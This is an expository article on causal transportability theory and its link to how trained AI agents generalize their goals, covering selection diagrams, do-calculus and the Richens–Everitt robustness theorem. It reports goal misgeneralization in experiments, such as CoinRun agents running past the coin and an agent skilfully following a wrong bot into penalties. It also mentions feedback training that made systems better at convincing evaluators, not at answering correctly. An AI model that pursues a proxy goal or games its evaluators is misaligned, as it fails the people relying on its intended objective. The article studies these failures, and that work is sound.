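# Causal transportability and the generalization of learned goals

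## Causal models, changed environments and learned goals

Causal transportability theory is the study of when causal knowledge gained in one environment still holds in another, such as whether a drug trial in one city predicts the drug's effect in a second city with older inhabitants. The same problem arises whenever people use a trained AI system in conditions that its training did not contain. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that performs well under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. But performance is always measured against some standard, and training can produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

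### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a numerical reward. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the trained agents into levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents mostly ran past it to the end.

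An agent could score badly in the new levels because it is no longer competent and walks into enemies or gets stuck under a ledge. It could also score badly while dodging every enemy and clearing every gap, if it uses those skills to reach the wrong place. The score does not distinguish these cases, since an agent that dies at the first obstacle and one that runs past the coin both earn 0.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that one agent can fail in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know at the start, and it trained alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully round the obstacles and collected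 one penalty after another. Its competence made the result worse, since an agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1 and this one scored well below zero.

The *intended goal* is the objective that the designers want the system to pursue, here reaching the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different objective, such as reaching the end of the level, that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The competent kind of failure is usually called *goal misgeneralization*. It occurs when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in a new situation.

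The last condition matters because a wrong reward can also produce a wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the difference by comparing the coin example with an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators but no better at giving correct answers. The training signal in that experiment favoured the wrong behaviour. In CoinRun the signal was correct throughout, and the coin would have given a reward of 10 in the new levels too, so changing the reward would not have fixed the problem.

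Researchers disagree somewhat on how to establish that an agent is pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path through a level, one in which it comes from something that optimizes some reward and one in which it comes from an arbitrary fixed rule of behaviour. They count the case as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the first explanation makes the observed paths more probable. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable outside small environments. Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring this capability out. On this view, an agent that could not recognize a coin in mid-level would lack skill. Neither definition requires the system to contain an explicit representation of a goal.

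*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the most formal definition of goal misgeneralization. An agent misgeneralizes if its behaviour is optimal for the intended objective in all training conditions, but in new conditions is optimal for some other objective and falls far short on the intended one. This definition suits proofs, but trained networks are rarely optimal for any objective, so experimenters use looser checks. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports scores on the proxy goal, which was not used in training, and scores on levels where the same behaviour serves both goals. A *distinguishing situation* is one where pursuing the proxy scores badly on the intended goal. If an agent does well on both measures but badly on the intended goal in a distinguishing situation, incompetence is a poor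 explanation.

### Graphs, mechanisms and interventions

The rule that places the coin changed between training and test, while the obstacles, the controls and the value of the coin stayed the same. Causal models let us state exactly what changed and what didn't.

A *causal graph* has one node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another where the first directly affects the second. "Directly" is relative to the choice of variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out: adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. The arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows into V are its direct causes, or parents, and the *mechanism* of V is the rule that produces V from them, written P(V | parents of V). A graph together with all its mechanisms is a *causal model*. Multiplying the mechanisms gives the probability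 of every combination of values:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

The same distribution can be factored in many other ways, but the causal factorization has a practical advantage. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The spread of altitudes differs between the two countries, but the physical mechanism by which altitude affects temperature should be much the same in both. So P(altitude) differs between the countries, while P(temperature | altitude) stays roughly the same. Someone who had instead learned P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature) would have to relearn both. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen propose as a general hypothesis that small changes in the world usually alter few mechanisms.

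An *intervention* is an outside change to one or more mechanisms. The simplest kind forces a variable to a fixed value and is written do(X = x). Computing its effect involves deleting the arrows into X, setting X to x, and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In the product above, this means dropping the factor for X and replacing X with x in the others. An intervention may also replace one rule with another without fixing the variable's value. For example, relocating the coin replaces the rule that puts it at the end with one that puts it at a random accessible spot.

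A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training environment and the environment of use, and the theory here models it as an intervention. Richens and Everitt give the examples of moved objects, noise added to inputs, and changed starting conditions in a game. They also name shifts that do not fit naturally, including changes to the set of variables and biased selection of which cases enter the data. A CoinRun level with a wholly new kind of object would fit the model poorly. When two environments share a graph and differ in known places, transportability theory marks those places on a selection diagram, which the next section explains.

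### Why correlation does not settle what an intervention will do

Let X and Y each take the value 0 or 1. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. Both are therefore 1 in 45% of cases, both are 0 in another 45%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5%. Suppose an observer has seen enough cases to be certain of these figures. What happens to Y if someone sets X to 1?

If X causes Y, the mechanism of Y gives Y = 1 with probability 0.9 whenever X is 1. Setting X to 1 by hand does not disturb that mechanism, so the probability that Y = 1 is still 0.9. If Y causes X, the intervention removes the arrow from Y to X and does not affect Y, so the probability is 0.5. A hidden variable Z could also cause both. If Z is 1 half the time, X always copies it and Y copies it 90% of the time, the model also reproduces the observed figures exactly. Setting X again has no effect on Y, so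 the probability is 0.5.

| True structure | Chance that Y = 1 on observing X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 after do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Z causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

More observations of the same kind would not help, because all three structures predict the same observations. The effect of do(X = 1) is not *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the assumptions together do not determine a unique answer. This does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. *Entropic Causality and Greedy Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2017) states that for any joint distribution of two variables X and Y, one can write Y as a function of X and independent noise, and also X as a function of Y and independent noise.

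Extra assumptions can break the tie. If the variables are continuous, the relation between them is linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve, the probabilities alone do fix the direction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For discrete variables with no restriction on the form of the mechanisms, they do not. An experiment settles the matter more simply: set X to 1 a few hundred times and count. (It would still not separate the second row from the third; for that one would have to set Y as well.)

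### Policies, utility and regret

The discussion so far has not involved an agent that has to act. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. *Utility*, known as reward in reinforcement learning, is a numerical measure of the agent's performance. A policy's *regret* in an environment is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best possible policy. Zero regret means no other policy would do better on average in that environment.

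Suppose an agent sees X and must guess Y, with a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. In the original environment, its best policy is to guess that Y equals X. This policy earns 0.9 on average whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and an agent could learn it from correlation alone. Suppose an intervention then flips X, turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. If X causes Y, then Y responds to the flipped value, so the old policy still earns 0.9 and its regret is zero. If Y causes X, the flip doesn't affect Y, so the old policy earns 0.1, the opposite guess would earn 0.9, and the regret is 0.8. An agent told about the flip can choose correctly in both cases only if something in it distinguishes them. Richens and Everitt built their proof on this intuition.

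Researchers draw such problems as *causal influence diagrams*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines these as causal graphs with three kinds of node: decisions, usually drawn as squares; utilities, drawn as diamonds, with no outgoing arrows; and ordinary variables, drawn as circles. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. A decision node has no mechanism until the agent supplies a policy, which turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model.

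For the coin, a simple diagram needs four ordinary variables: the layout of obstacles, the position of the level's end, the position of the coin, and the picture on the screen. The first three have arrows into the picture, and the picture has an arrow into the decision, which is the agent's route. The utility depends on the layout, the coin and the route, and equals 10 if the route gets safely to the coin. In training there is one more arrow, from the end of the level to the coin, because the coin's mechanism simply copies the position of the end. (Treating a whole run as one decision is a simplification. In the real game every move alters what the agent meets next, and Richens and Everitt's theorems leave out decisions that affect the score by way of the environment.)

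The test levels come from an intervention on the coin's position, which deletes that last arrow. Jumping and dodging work as before, so the agent's skills carry over. We can add a second utility node, the proxy, which has no arrow from the coin and equals 10 when the agent reaches the end of the level. Throughout training, the two nodes always have the same value, and the same policies are best for both. If the intervention makes the coin equally likely to land in any of ten places, including the end, and an agent running to the end collects only a coin lying there, that agent gets an average intended utility of 1, compared with 10 for a coin-seeking agent. Its regret rises from 0 to 9 under the intended utility but stays at 0 under the proxy utility.

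This resembles the puzzle of X and Y, in that two hypotheses agree on all the training data but differ under an intervention. However, the causal direction between X and Y is a fact about the environment, and an agent that gets it wrong will eventually lose utility by its own standard. An agent that runs to the end of the level may have made no mistake about the environment.

### The two questions

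The first question is whether theorems that link robustness to causal models constrain which goal a system pursues. They might, because an agent with low regret on the intended utility wherever the coin lies has to take account of the coin, and an agent that only looks for the end fails that test. But Richens and Everitt also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for *any* utility defined on its variables, so a coin-seeker and an end-seeker could share the same model. And as Friedl and colleagues observe, their theorem takes the utility as given and fixed, whereas a trained system may have internalized a different one.

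The other question is whether the theorems constrain forecasts of AI capability. Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causal models, has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. Someone who accepts this, and who thinks that systems trained largely on recorded data are in the observer's position with X and Y, will expect progress to stall. But the theorem also supports the inference that a system that stays competent under a wide enough range of changes already has a causal model, however its makers trained it. Richens and Everitt warn that a system may have an incentive to learn such a model without being able to learn it from the available data. The theorems don't establish what changes real systems can cope with, so they don't settle which inference applies.

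Three kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A proof establishes what must be true of every agent and environment that meets its assumptions, but not whether any actual system meets them. In a controlled experiment, researchers build the training environment and vary one feature of it, which can show that the feature changes what the system learns to pursue, at least in that setting. Testing an already trained model can show how it behaves in the cases tried, but seldom which part of its training caused that behavior.

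## When causal knowledge carries over to a new environment

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim began transportability theory in 2011. They asked when experiments in a source environment determine what an intervention would do in a target environment, where researchers can only observe. Statisticians had long discussed this problem under the name "external validity", but mostly by listing threats, or things that could go wrong. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) looked instead for assumptions under which the transfer is valid. They remark that researchers look prudent when they cite threats but invite criticism when they state an assumption openly.

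### Identifiability and transportability

The formal definition of identifiability compares models. Let A be a set of assumptions, such as a causal graph, and let Q be a quantity that every fully specified model determines, such as the chance of recovery after do(X = 1). Write P(M) for the distribution of observations that a model M generates. Then Q is identifiable from observations, given A, if for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy A:

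P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

The mechanisms can stay unknown as long as their unknown details don't change the value of Q. Q is not identifiable if two models satisfy A and generate the same observations but give different values of Q.

Let P be the distribution of observations in the source environment, I the results of every possible experiment there, and P∗ the distribution of observations in the target environment. A causal effect in the target is *transportable* if P, I and P∗ determine it uniquely, given the assumptions about how the two environments are related. The definition assumes that all three are known exactly, so small samples cannot cause a failure of transportability.

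### Selection diagrams

A *selection diagram* represents those assumptions. It consists of the causal graph the two environments share, plus an extra node S pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. A variable's mechanism here includes the distribution of any unobserved factors that directly affect the variable.

The strong assumptions in a selection diagram are the missing S nodes. An S node pointing to a variable means only that the variable's mechanism might differ between the two environments, whereas a missing S node means that the mechanism is exactly the same in both. In CoinRun, one S node would point to the coin's position. Leaving S nodes off everything else means assuming, for example, that the rules that lay out the obstacles and draw the screen have not changed.

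An analyst who knows nothing about how two environments are related has to put an S node on every variable. The source data are then useless, and the effect is transportable only if the target's own observations identify it. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing how environments are related is more demanding than knowing enough to draw a graph of one, but they regard it as a prerequisite for any justified transfer.

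### Reweighting a drug trial

Suppose researchers run a randomized trial of a drug in a source city and want to predict its effect in a target city with an older population. Let X be treatment, Y recovery and Z age group. Age affects both recovery and who takes the drug when people choose for themselves. The only S node points to age.

In the trial, 90% of the treated young people recover and 50% of the treated old people do. The source city is 80% young, so if everyone there took the drug the recovery rate would be:

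0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The target city is 30% young. No S node points to recovery, so the rate within each age group carries over, and only the weights change:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

The general version is a *transport formula*:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

The first factor comes from the trial in the source and the second from observational data on the target, such as a census, so nobody has to run an experiment in the target city. This is transport by *recalibration*. Demographers have reweighted figures in this way for over a century, and the theory adds the conditions under which doing so is valid.

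Sometimes no reweighting is necessary. In *direct transport*, the effect is the same in both environments. This happens if the only S node points to X, meaning that the cities differ only in who chooses to take the drug, which a randomized trial overrides. In *trivial transport*, the target's own observations identify the effect, so the source experiments are unnecessary. For example, if S points to recovery but no other factor influences both treatment and recovery, comparing treated and untreated people in the target gives the correct effect, even though recovery may work differently there.

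### The same figures under a different diagram

The correct formula depends on the diagram as well as the data. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language proficiency. Suppose proficiency affects neither treatment nor recovery but correlates with both because it reflects age, which nobody recorded. The trial results are the same as before, with 90% recovery in the low-proficiency group, which makes up 80% of the source, and 50% in the high-proficiency group. In the target, 30% of people are in the low-proficiency group.

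If residents of the target city are more proficient in languages because they learn them earlier in life, and ages in the two cities are the same, the drug will work as well in the target as in the source. The right estimate is then 0.82, and reweighting to 0.62 would be a mistake. If they are more proficient because they are older, 0.82 is wrong. Because the recorded figures fit both explanations, Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

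A third formula applies when Z lies on the path from treatment to outcome. Suppose the drug lowers cholesterol in some patients, and that 90% of patients with low cholesterol after treatment recover, compared with 50% of the others. The cities differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug. If nothing hidden affects both treatment and cholesterol, the formula weights these recovery rates by the share of treated people in the target city at each cholesterol level, P∗(z | x). If 30% of treated people there have low cholesterol but only 20% of the whole population does, the recovery rate under treatment is 62%. Weighting by the whole population would incorrectly give 58%.

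### When the outcome's own mechanism may differ

If the age example also has an S node pointing to recovery, the target's recovery rate is still a weighted average over age groups, but we can no longer take the rate for each group from the trial. The source data are compatible with a 20% recovery rate among treated old people in the target, which would make the overall rate 41%, and with an 80% recovery rate, which would make it 83%.

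Observing the target environment is enough to determine the drug's effect there if treatment and recovery have no hidden common cause, but it may not be if they do. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves this with a pair of models, which we can turn into a story about the drug, leaving age aside.

In both cities, half the people have a hidden trait, and people take the drug exactly when they have it. In the source, people recover only if they have the trait and go untreated, or lack it and get the drug. So nobody in the source recovers when left to themselves, but half the treated people in a randomized trial do. In the target, everyone recovers when left to themselves. This could be because people there recover only if they have both the trait and the drug or neither, or because everyone there recovers whatever happens.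 Both hypotheses fit every observation in the target and every possible experiment in the source. But if a health authority gave the drug to everyone in the target, half would recover under the first hypothesis and all would recover under the second. More source experiments would not help, since the hypotheses differ only in how recovery works in the target.

Bareinboim and Pearl show that an effect can also fail to be transportable when no S node points to the outcome Y, because a mechanism upstream of Y is confounded and may differ between environments.

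### The rules of do-calculus

In small graphs like these, one can find the formula by inspection. For larger graphs, Pearl's *do-calculus* (1995) reduces the problem to algebra. It has three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain interventions, and each applies when the graph guarantees that certain variables are independent.

Two variables are independent, given what we have observed, if every path between them is blocked. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Observing a variable in the middle of a causal chain blocks the path, and so does observing a common cause. A common effect blocks the path unless we observe it or one of its consequences. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but they become dependent once we learn that at least one came up tails.

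Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, gives the rules in symbols. In words they are roughly as follows, where Z is any variable and the formula may already contain other interventions and observations:

1. An observation of Z can enter or leave the formula if it adds no information about Y.
2. Setting Z and observing Z are interchangeable if every unblocked path between Z and Y begins with an arrow out of Z. No hidden common cause is then producing part of the association.
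3. An intervention on Z can enter or leave the formula if it has no effect on Y, given everything else in the formula.

To apply the rules to transport, we treat the target environment as an observation, s∗, of the selection node. For the drug and age:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s∗) P(z | do(x), s∗)

Rule 1 removes s∗ from the first factor, because once we know someone's age and treatment, their city gives no further information about recovery. Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second factor, because taking a drug does not change anyone's age. This gives the transport formula above. The aim is always to separate s∗ from the interventions, because we can estimate terms without s∗ from experiments in the source and terms without an intervention by observing the target.

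### What completeness means

Shpitser and Pearl, and also Huang and Valtorta, proved in 2006 that whenever a causal effect is identifiable from a graph and observations, some sequence of the three rules derives it. So if no sequence of the rules gives a formula, no other method can find one from the same graph and observations. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the rules are also complete for transporting an effect from one source to one target.

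They also gave an algorithm that always finishes. It splits the effect into factors and tries to transport each one directly from the source. Where that fails, it tries to identify the factor from observations in the target. If neither works, it stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible, a pattern they call an *s-hedge*. Wherever an s-hedge occurs, two models can produce all the same data but different effects, as in the story of the hidden trait. So when the algorithm fails, no other method could determine the effect from the same data and diagram, though a method that makes further assumptions might.

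### Several sources and soft interventions

Researchers have relaxed the original setting in several ways. In *Causal Transportability of Experiments on Controllable Subsets of Variables*, Lee and Honavar (2013) considered sources where experimenters can control only some variables, and found that do-calculus is still complete. Another extension combines several sources. Ordinary meta-analysis takes a weighted average of different studies, which Pearl describes as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". A selection diagram for each study makes it possible to use only the mechanisms that study shares with the target, and the combined studies can then support a conclusion about the target even when no single study can.

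The original theory also dealt only with interventions that fix a variable at a value. A *soft intervention* instead gives the variable a new rule, as when the coin moves to a random place or an agent adopts a new policy. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) extended the theory to soft interventions.

In one example, a hospital plans a new two-stage treatment protocol. Doctors give a first treatment, check whether a secondary condition develops, and then decide on a second treatment. Hospitals A and B have each run a trial, but hospital A's patients differ from the planning hospital's in how survival depends on treatment, and hospital B's differ in how the secondary condition arises. Neither trial alone is enough to predict the new protocol's results. The planning hospital can predict them by combining the behaviour of the secondary condition in hospital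 A's trial with the survival rates in hospital B's. It needs no data on the rules for giving the treatments, because the new protocol specifies them.

Correa and Bareinboim prove that the effect of a soft intervention is transportable exactly when a corresponding effect of fixing the same variables is transportable. They also prove that an extended set of rules, the σ-calculus, is complete.

### Bounds where no unique answer exists

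Even when an effect is not transportable, the available data can still limit its possible values. In the story of the hidden trait, half the people in the target take the drug and recover, and they would still recover if everyone took it. The other half never took the drug, so any number of them might recover on it. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug is therefore between 50% and 100%, and the two hypotheses correspond to the ends of that range.

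Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, developed a general method for computing bounds of this kind. They consider a harder situation, with observations from one or more sources and none from the target. The quantity of interest is usually the error rate of a predictor, and the method finds its highest possible value over all models that fit the source data and the selection diagram. (Applying the method to the negative of a quantity gives a lower bound.)

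When X and Y each take two values, the calculation is simple. Whatever the hidden factors are, an individual's Y can respond to X in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. A model of one environment reduces to eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of X and a response type. The probabilities for each source must reproduce that source's data, and environments that share a mechanism must share the corresponding probabilities. A standard optimization then finds the worst case for the target. In one example, the target shares the mechanism of Y with one source and the mechanism of X with another. The prediction that Y is the opposite of X is wrong about 11% of the time in one source and 6% in the other, and the method shows that it is wrong at most about 18% of the time in the target.

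For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the list of probabilities with one neural network per mechanism, and environments that share a mechanism use the same network parameters for it. They tested this on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the task is to say whether the digit is at least five. Colour agreed with the right answer 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed the colouring rule to change in the target. A predictor trained in the ordinary way had a worst-case error rate of about 95% in the target. Two training methods designed for robustness had worst-case error rates of 90% and 65%, still worse than guessing.

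Their own procedure constructs the worst target for the current predictor, retrains the predictor on all the targets constructed so far, and repeats. Its final worst case was about 25%, which is the best possible. They point out that the comparison is uneven, because only their procedure received the selection diagram. The diagram supplied the information that colour might stop being a useful clue.

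### Doing without a known graph

In practice, researchers rarely know the graph. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, propose a way to test for transportability directly, using a trial from the source and ordinary medical records from the target. They look for a set of patient characteristics Z, measured before treatment, that does two jobs. It must account for all the relevant differences between the populations, and it must account for every common cause of treatment and recovery. If Z does both, then:

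P(y | do(x), z) = P∗(y | x, z)

Patients with the same characteristics should have the same outcomes in the source trial and in the target's records, which can be checked against the data. The method scores each candidate set by how well the target's records predict the trial's results.

The method replaces the graph with a weaker assumption. The two sides could match by accident if the bias from hidden causes in the records cancelled the difference between the populations, and Lelova and colleagues assume that this does not occur. If the method finds no suitable set, it returns no estimate, even when someone who knew the graph could have used the trial alone.

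### The causal hierarchy theorem

All these methods need some causal assumption or experiment to start from. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) explain why in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They distinguish three layers of facts about a system: what one would observe, what would happen under interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which states that for almost every causal model, the facts in one layer do not determine all the facts in the layer above. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception.

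For every causal model, without exception, there is another that generates exactly the same observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. Even a complete lack of correlation between a treatment and recovery doesn't prove that the treatment has no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case where the two variables look like independent fair coins. In one model, the treatment does nothing, and half the patients would recover if all of them got it. In another model that generates the same observations, three quarters would recover.

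Their drug example shows how badly observational data can mislead. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The rates differ because the drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and doctors have been giving it mostly to resistant patients, who show a telltale symptom.

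Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference from observations is still possible despite the theorem. The theorem concerns the whole set of interventional facts and assumes almost nothing about the system, so particular effects may still be identifiable once someone supplies a causal graph. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about observations and notes that researchers sometimes defend an added assumption by arguing that it excludes only a negligible share of the possible models.

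*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a fixed-length description can be enough to answer every observational question, while answering the interventional questions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables. The paper infers that training a model to predict observations does not necessarily make it competent about interventions. This is a worst-case result for specially structured systems and does not show what usually happens.

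### Assumptions that a diagram does not express

The theory's impossibility proofs apply when an analyst assumes only the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore call their results a worst-case analysis, and say that assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can make further transfers possible. Suppose a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by exactly 10 points, in every city, whatever else affects it. Suppose also that an S node points to blood pressure and hidden factors influence who takes the drug, so the effect is not transportable from the diagram alone. If the average in the target is 140 and half the people there take the drug, the constant effect implies that the average would be 145 if nobody took it and 135 if everyone did. *Intervention Generalization* (2023) lists other methods that predict the effects of untried treatments from similar assumptions, including some that use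 ordinary supervised learning.

A good predictor in a new environment need not track causes either. Jalaldoust and colleagues describe a variable Y with ten direct causes. Another variable, W, shares a hidden cause with Y, and a third, Z, is a consequence of Y that copies it 90% of the time and copies W otherwise. They compare three ways of predicting Y:

| Prediction based on | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
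|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The predictor that uses W does best in both sources but fails in the target, where W has become much noisier. The predictor that uses only the causes of Y is stable but mediocre. The best choice uses an effect of Y and ignores Y's causes. Its error stays at about 5% in the worst target the diagram allows.

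An analyst needs the diagram to know in advance that Z is safe, but a learner can do well without knowing this. Every learning system has *inductive biases*, which are tendencies to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data about equally well. A system biased towards rules with a single input might settle on Z and perform well in the target without representing which variable causes which, as long as the mechanism of Z stays the same. Transportability theory alone therefore does not show that a learner needs a causal model to cope with a new environment. Richens and Everitt's theorem rules out this case by requiring good performance under a large family of interventions, which a lucky bias of this kind would not be enough to produce.

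## The proof that robustness requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt prove their theorem by showing how an observer who knows the agent's utility could work out the causal model from the agent's choices.

### Local interventions and their mixtures

The procedure needs changes to the environment that make sense whatever the true graph is. A soft intervention that makes Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already causes X, so nobody could safely specify it without knowing part of the answer. Richens and Everitt therefore use *local interventions*, which change the value of a variable without reference to any other variable. The usual mechanism produces a value v′, and the intervention replaces it with f(v′). If σ stands for this intervention on V, then:

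P(v | parents of V; σ) = Σ P(v′ | parents of V), summing over all v′ with f(v′) = v

When f is constant, a local intervention fixes a variable at one value. Other local interventions move an object three steps to the right or swap the values 0 and 1.

A variable can still depend on its causes after a local intervention. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives the example of a coin that decides whether someone throws a six-sided or a twelve-sided die. An intervention adds 1 to the result, except that a 12 becomes a 1. The new result still depends on the coin.

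A *mixture* of local interventions picks one at random, with specified probabilities. No single local intervention can turn a coin that always lands heads into a fair one, because the intervention's function f sends heads to only one value, but an equal mixture of "set to heads" and "set to tails" can. Mixtures of interventions that fix every variable can produce any distribution over the variables.

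### The agent and its task

Richens and Everitt represent the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes a shift σ and returns the policy the agent would use in the changed environment. Friedl and colleagues adopt this definition and describe an agent that answers questions about the weather. If a capable agent has information that the wind measurements have changed, it estimates the wind from its prior knowledge and the other measurements instead of repeating the wind reading.

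A policy oracle is δ-optimal if its regret is at most δ under every shift in the family. The family consists of all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables, along with shifts that hide some of the agent's usual observations. The definition does not specify how the agent arrives at its policies.

The environment has a finite number of possible states, and its variables include every common cause of any two of them. The agent makes one decision and has one utility. Two further assumptions restrict the task:

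1. The decision does not affect anything in the environment that goes on to affect the utility. Richens and Everitt call such tasks *unmediated*. Weather forecasting is an example, because a forecast does not change the weather.
2. The best policy depends on the environment, meaning that at least two distributions of the variables have different best policies. Without this assumption, an agent choosing between a certain 10 and a certain 5 would be perfectly robust and would not need to know anything about the world.

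Together these imply that no single action is best in every state of the environment, so an observer can always find a shift that changes the agent's choice.

### Theorem 1: optimal agents

Theorem 1 states that, for almost all environments that satisfy both assumptions, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution over all ancestors of the utility. An ancestor is any variable with a chain of arrows leading to the utility, including variables that neither the agent nor the observer can see.

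"Almost all" refers to the numbers that define an environment: the probabilities in its mechanisms and the utility of each outcome. The procedure fails only if these numbers exactly satisfy certain polynomial equations, so the exceptions have measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

Exceptions can still be ordinary. Suppose the utility includes a bonus that depends on a variable W but is the same for every action. W affects the utility but never which action is best, so the agent's policies contain no information about it. Random payoffs would almost never include a bonus that is exactly equal across actions, but a task designer could easily add one. Richens and Everitt give a similar example, in which a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average.

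### The proof with two hidden variables

Let X and Y be hidden variables that each take the value 0 or 1, and let the agent choose between action 0 and action 1 without observing anything. Action 0 earns 1 more than action 1 if Y = 0, and 1 less if Y = 1. The observer knows these payoffs but not how likely each value of Y is or whether X affects Y.

Start with the shift do(X = 0), and let p be the probability that Y = 0 under this shift. The expected advantage of action 0 is:

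A = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The agent's choice under do(X = 0) reveals only whether A is positive or negative. To find its size, the observer mixes this shift with another one whose effect on the payoffs is already known. The second shift fixes X = 0 and Y = 1, so action 0 is certain to lose by 1. If the first shift occurs with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, the expected advantage of action 0 is:

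q × A + (1 − q) × (−1)

This rises steadily with q and reaches zero at q = 1/(1 + A). An optimal agent takes action 1 below that point and action 0 above it. The observer can locate the switching point by trying many random values of q and recording how often the agent takes action 1. If the agent switches at q = 0.714, then A = 1/0.714 − 1 = 0.4, and so p = 0.7. (The simplified proof in Richens and Everitt's appendix prints the inequality the wrong way round, as if action 0 were best below the switching point. Their full proof has it right.)

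Next, the observer repeats the procedure for do(X = 1). Suppose that Y = 0 now has a probability of 0.1, so action 0 has an expected advantage of −0.8. Action 1 is best, so the observer mixes in a shift that favours action 0, fixing X = 1 and Y = 0. The agent switches at q = 0.556, from which the observer recovers the probability of 0.1. Since changing X has moved the probability that Y = 0 from 0.7 to 0.1, X must affect Y. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through an example with the same probabilities.

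One unknown remains: how often X is 0 when nobody interferes. The observer mixes the unchanged environment with do(Y = 1). If the agent switches at q = 0.909, action 0 has an expected advantage of 0.1 in the unchanged environment. This must be the average of 0.4 and −0.8, weighted by how often X is 0 and 1:

0.4 × P(X = 0) − 0.8 × P(X = 1) = 0.1

So X is 0 with probability 0.75. The observer now has the whole causal model without ever having seen X or Y.

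The general proof works up the graph in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those. For each variable V, the observer hides the agent's observations, fixes every variable that is not on one chosen path from V to the utility, and merges V's values into two. The switching point then gives an equation with a single unknown:

P(V = v | parents of V) = (Q − β″) / (β′ − β″)

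Here Q is the measured advantage of one action over another. β′ is the advantage if V took the first of its two values, and β″ is the advantage if V took the second. Earlier steps have determined both. In the example, Q = 0.4, β′ = 1 and β″ = −1, so the probability is 0.7. To find V's direct causes, the observer changes the other variables one at a time and notes which changes alter this probability. When a variable matters only because the agent sees it, such as a symptom that indicates a disease, the observer leaves one observation visible.

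### Theorem 2: agents that make mistakes

Real agents are rarely optimal. Theorem 2 states that if the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model, in which each probability differs from the true one by at most γ(δ). This bound is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly for small δ.

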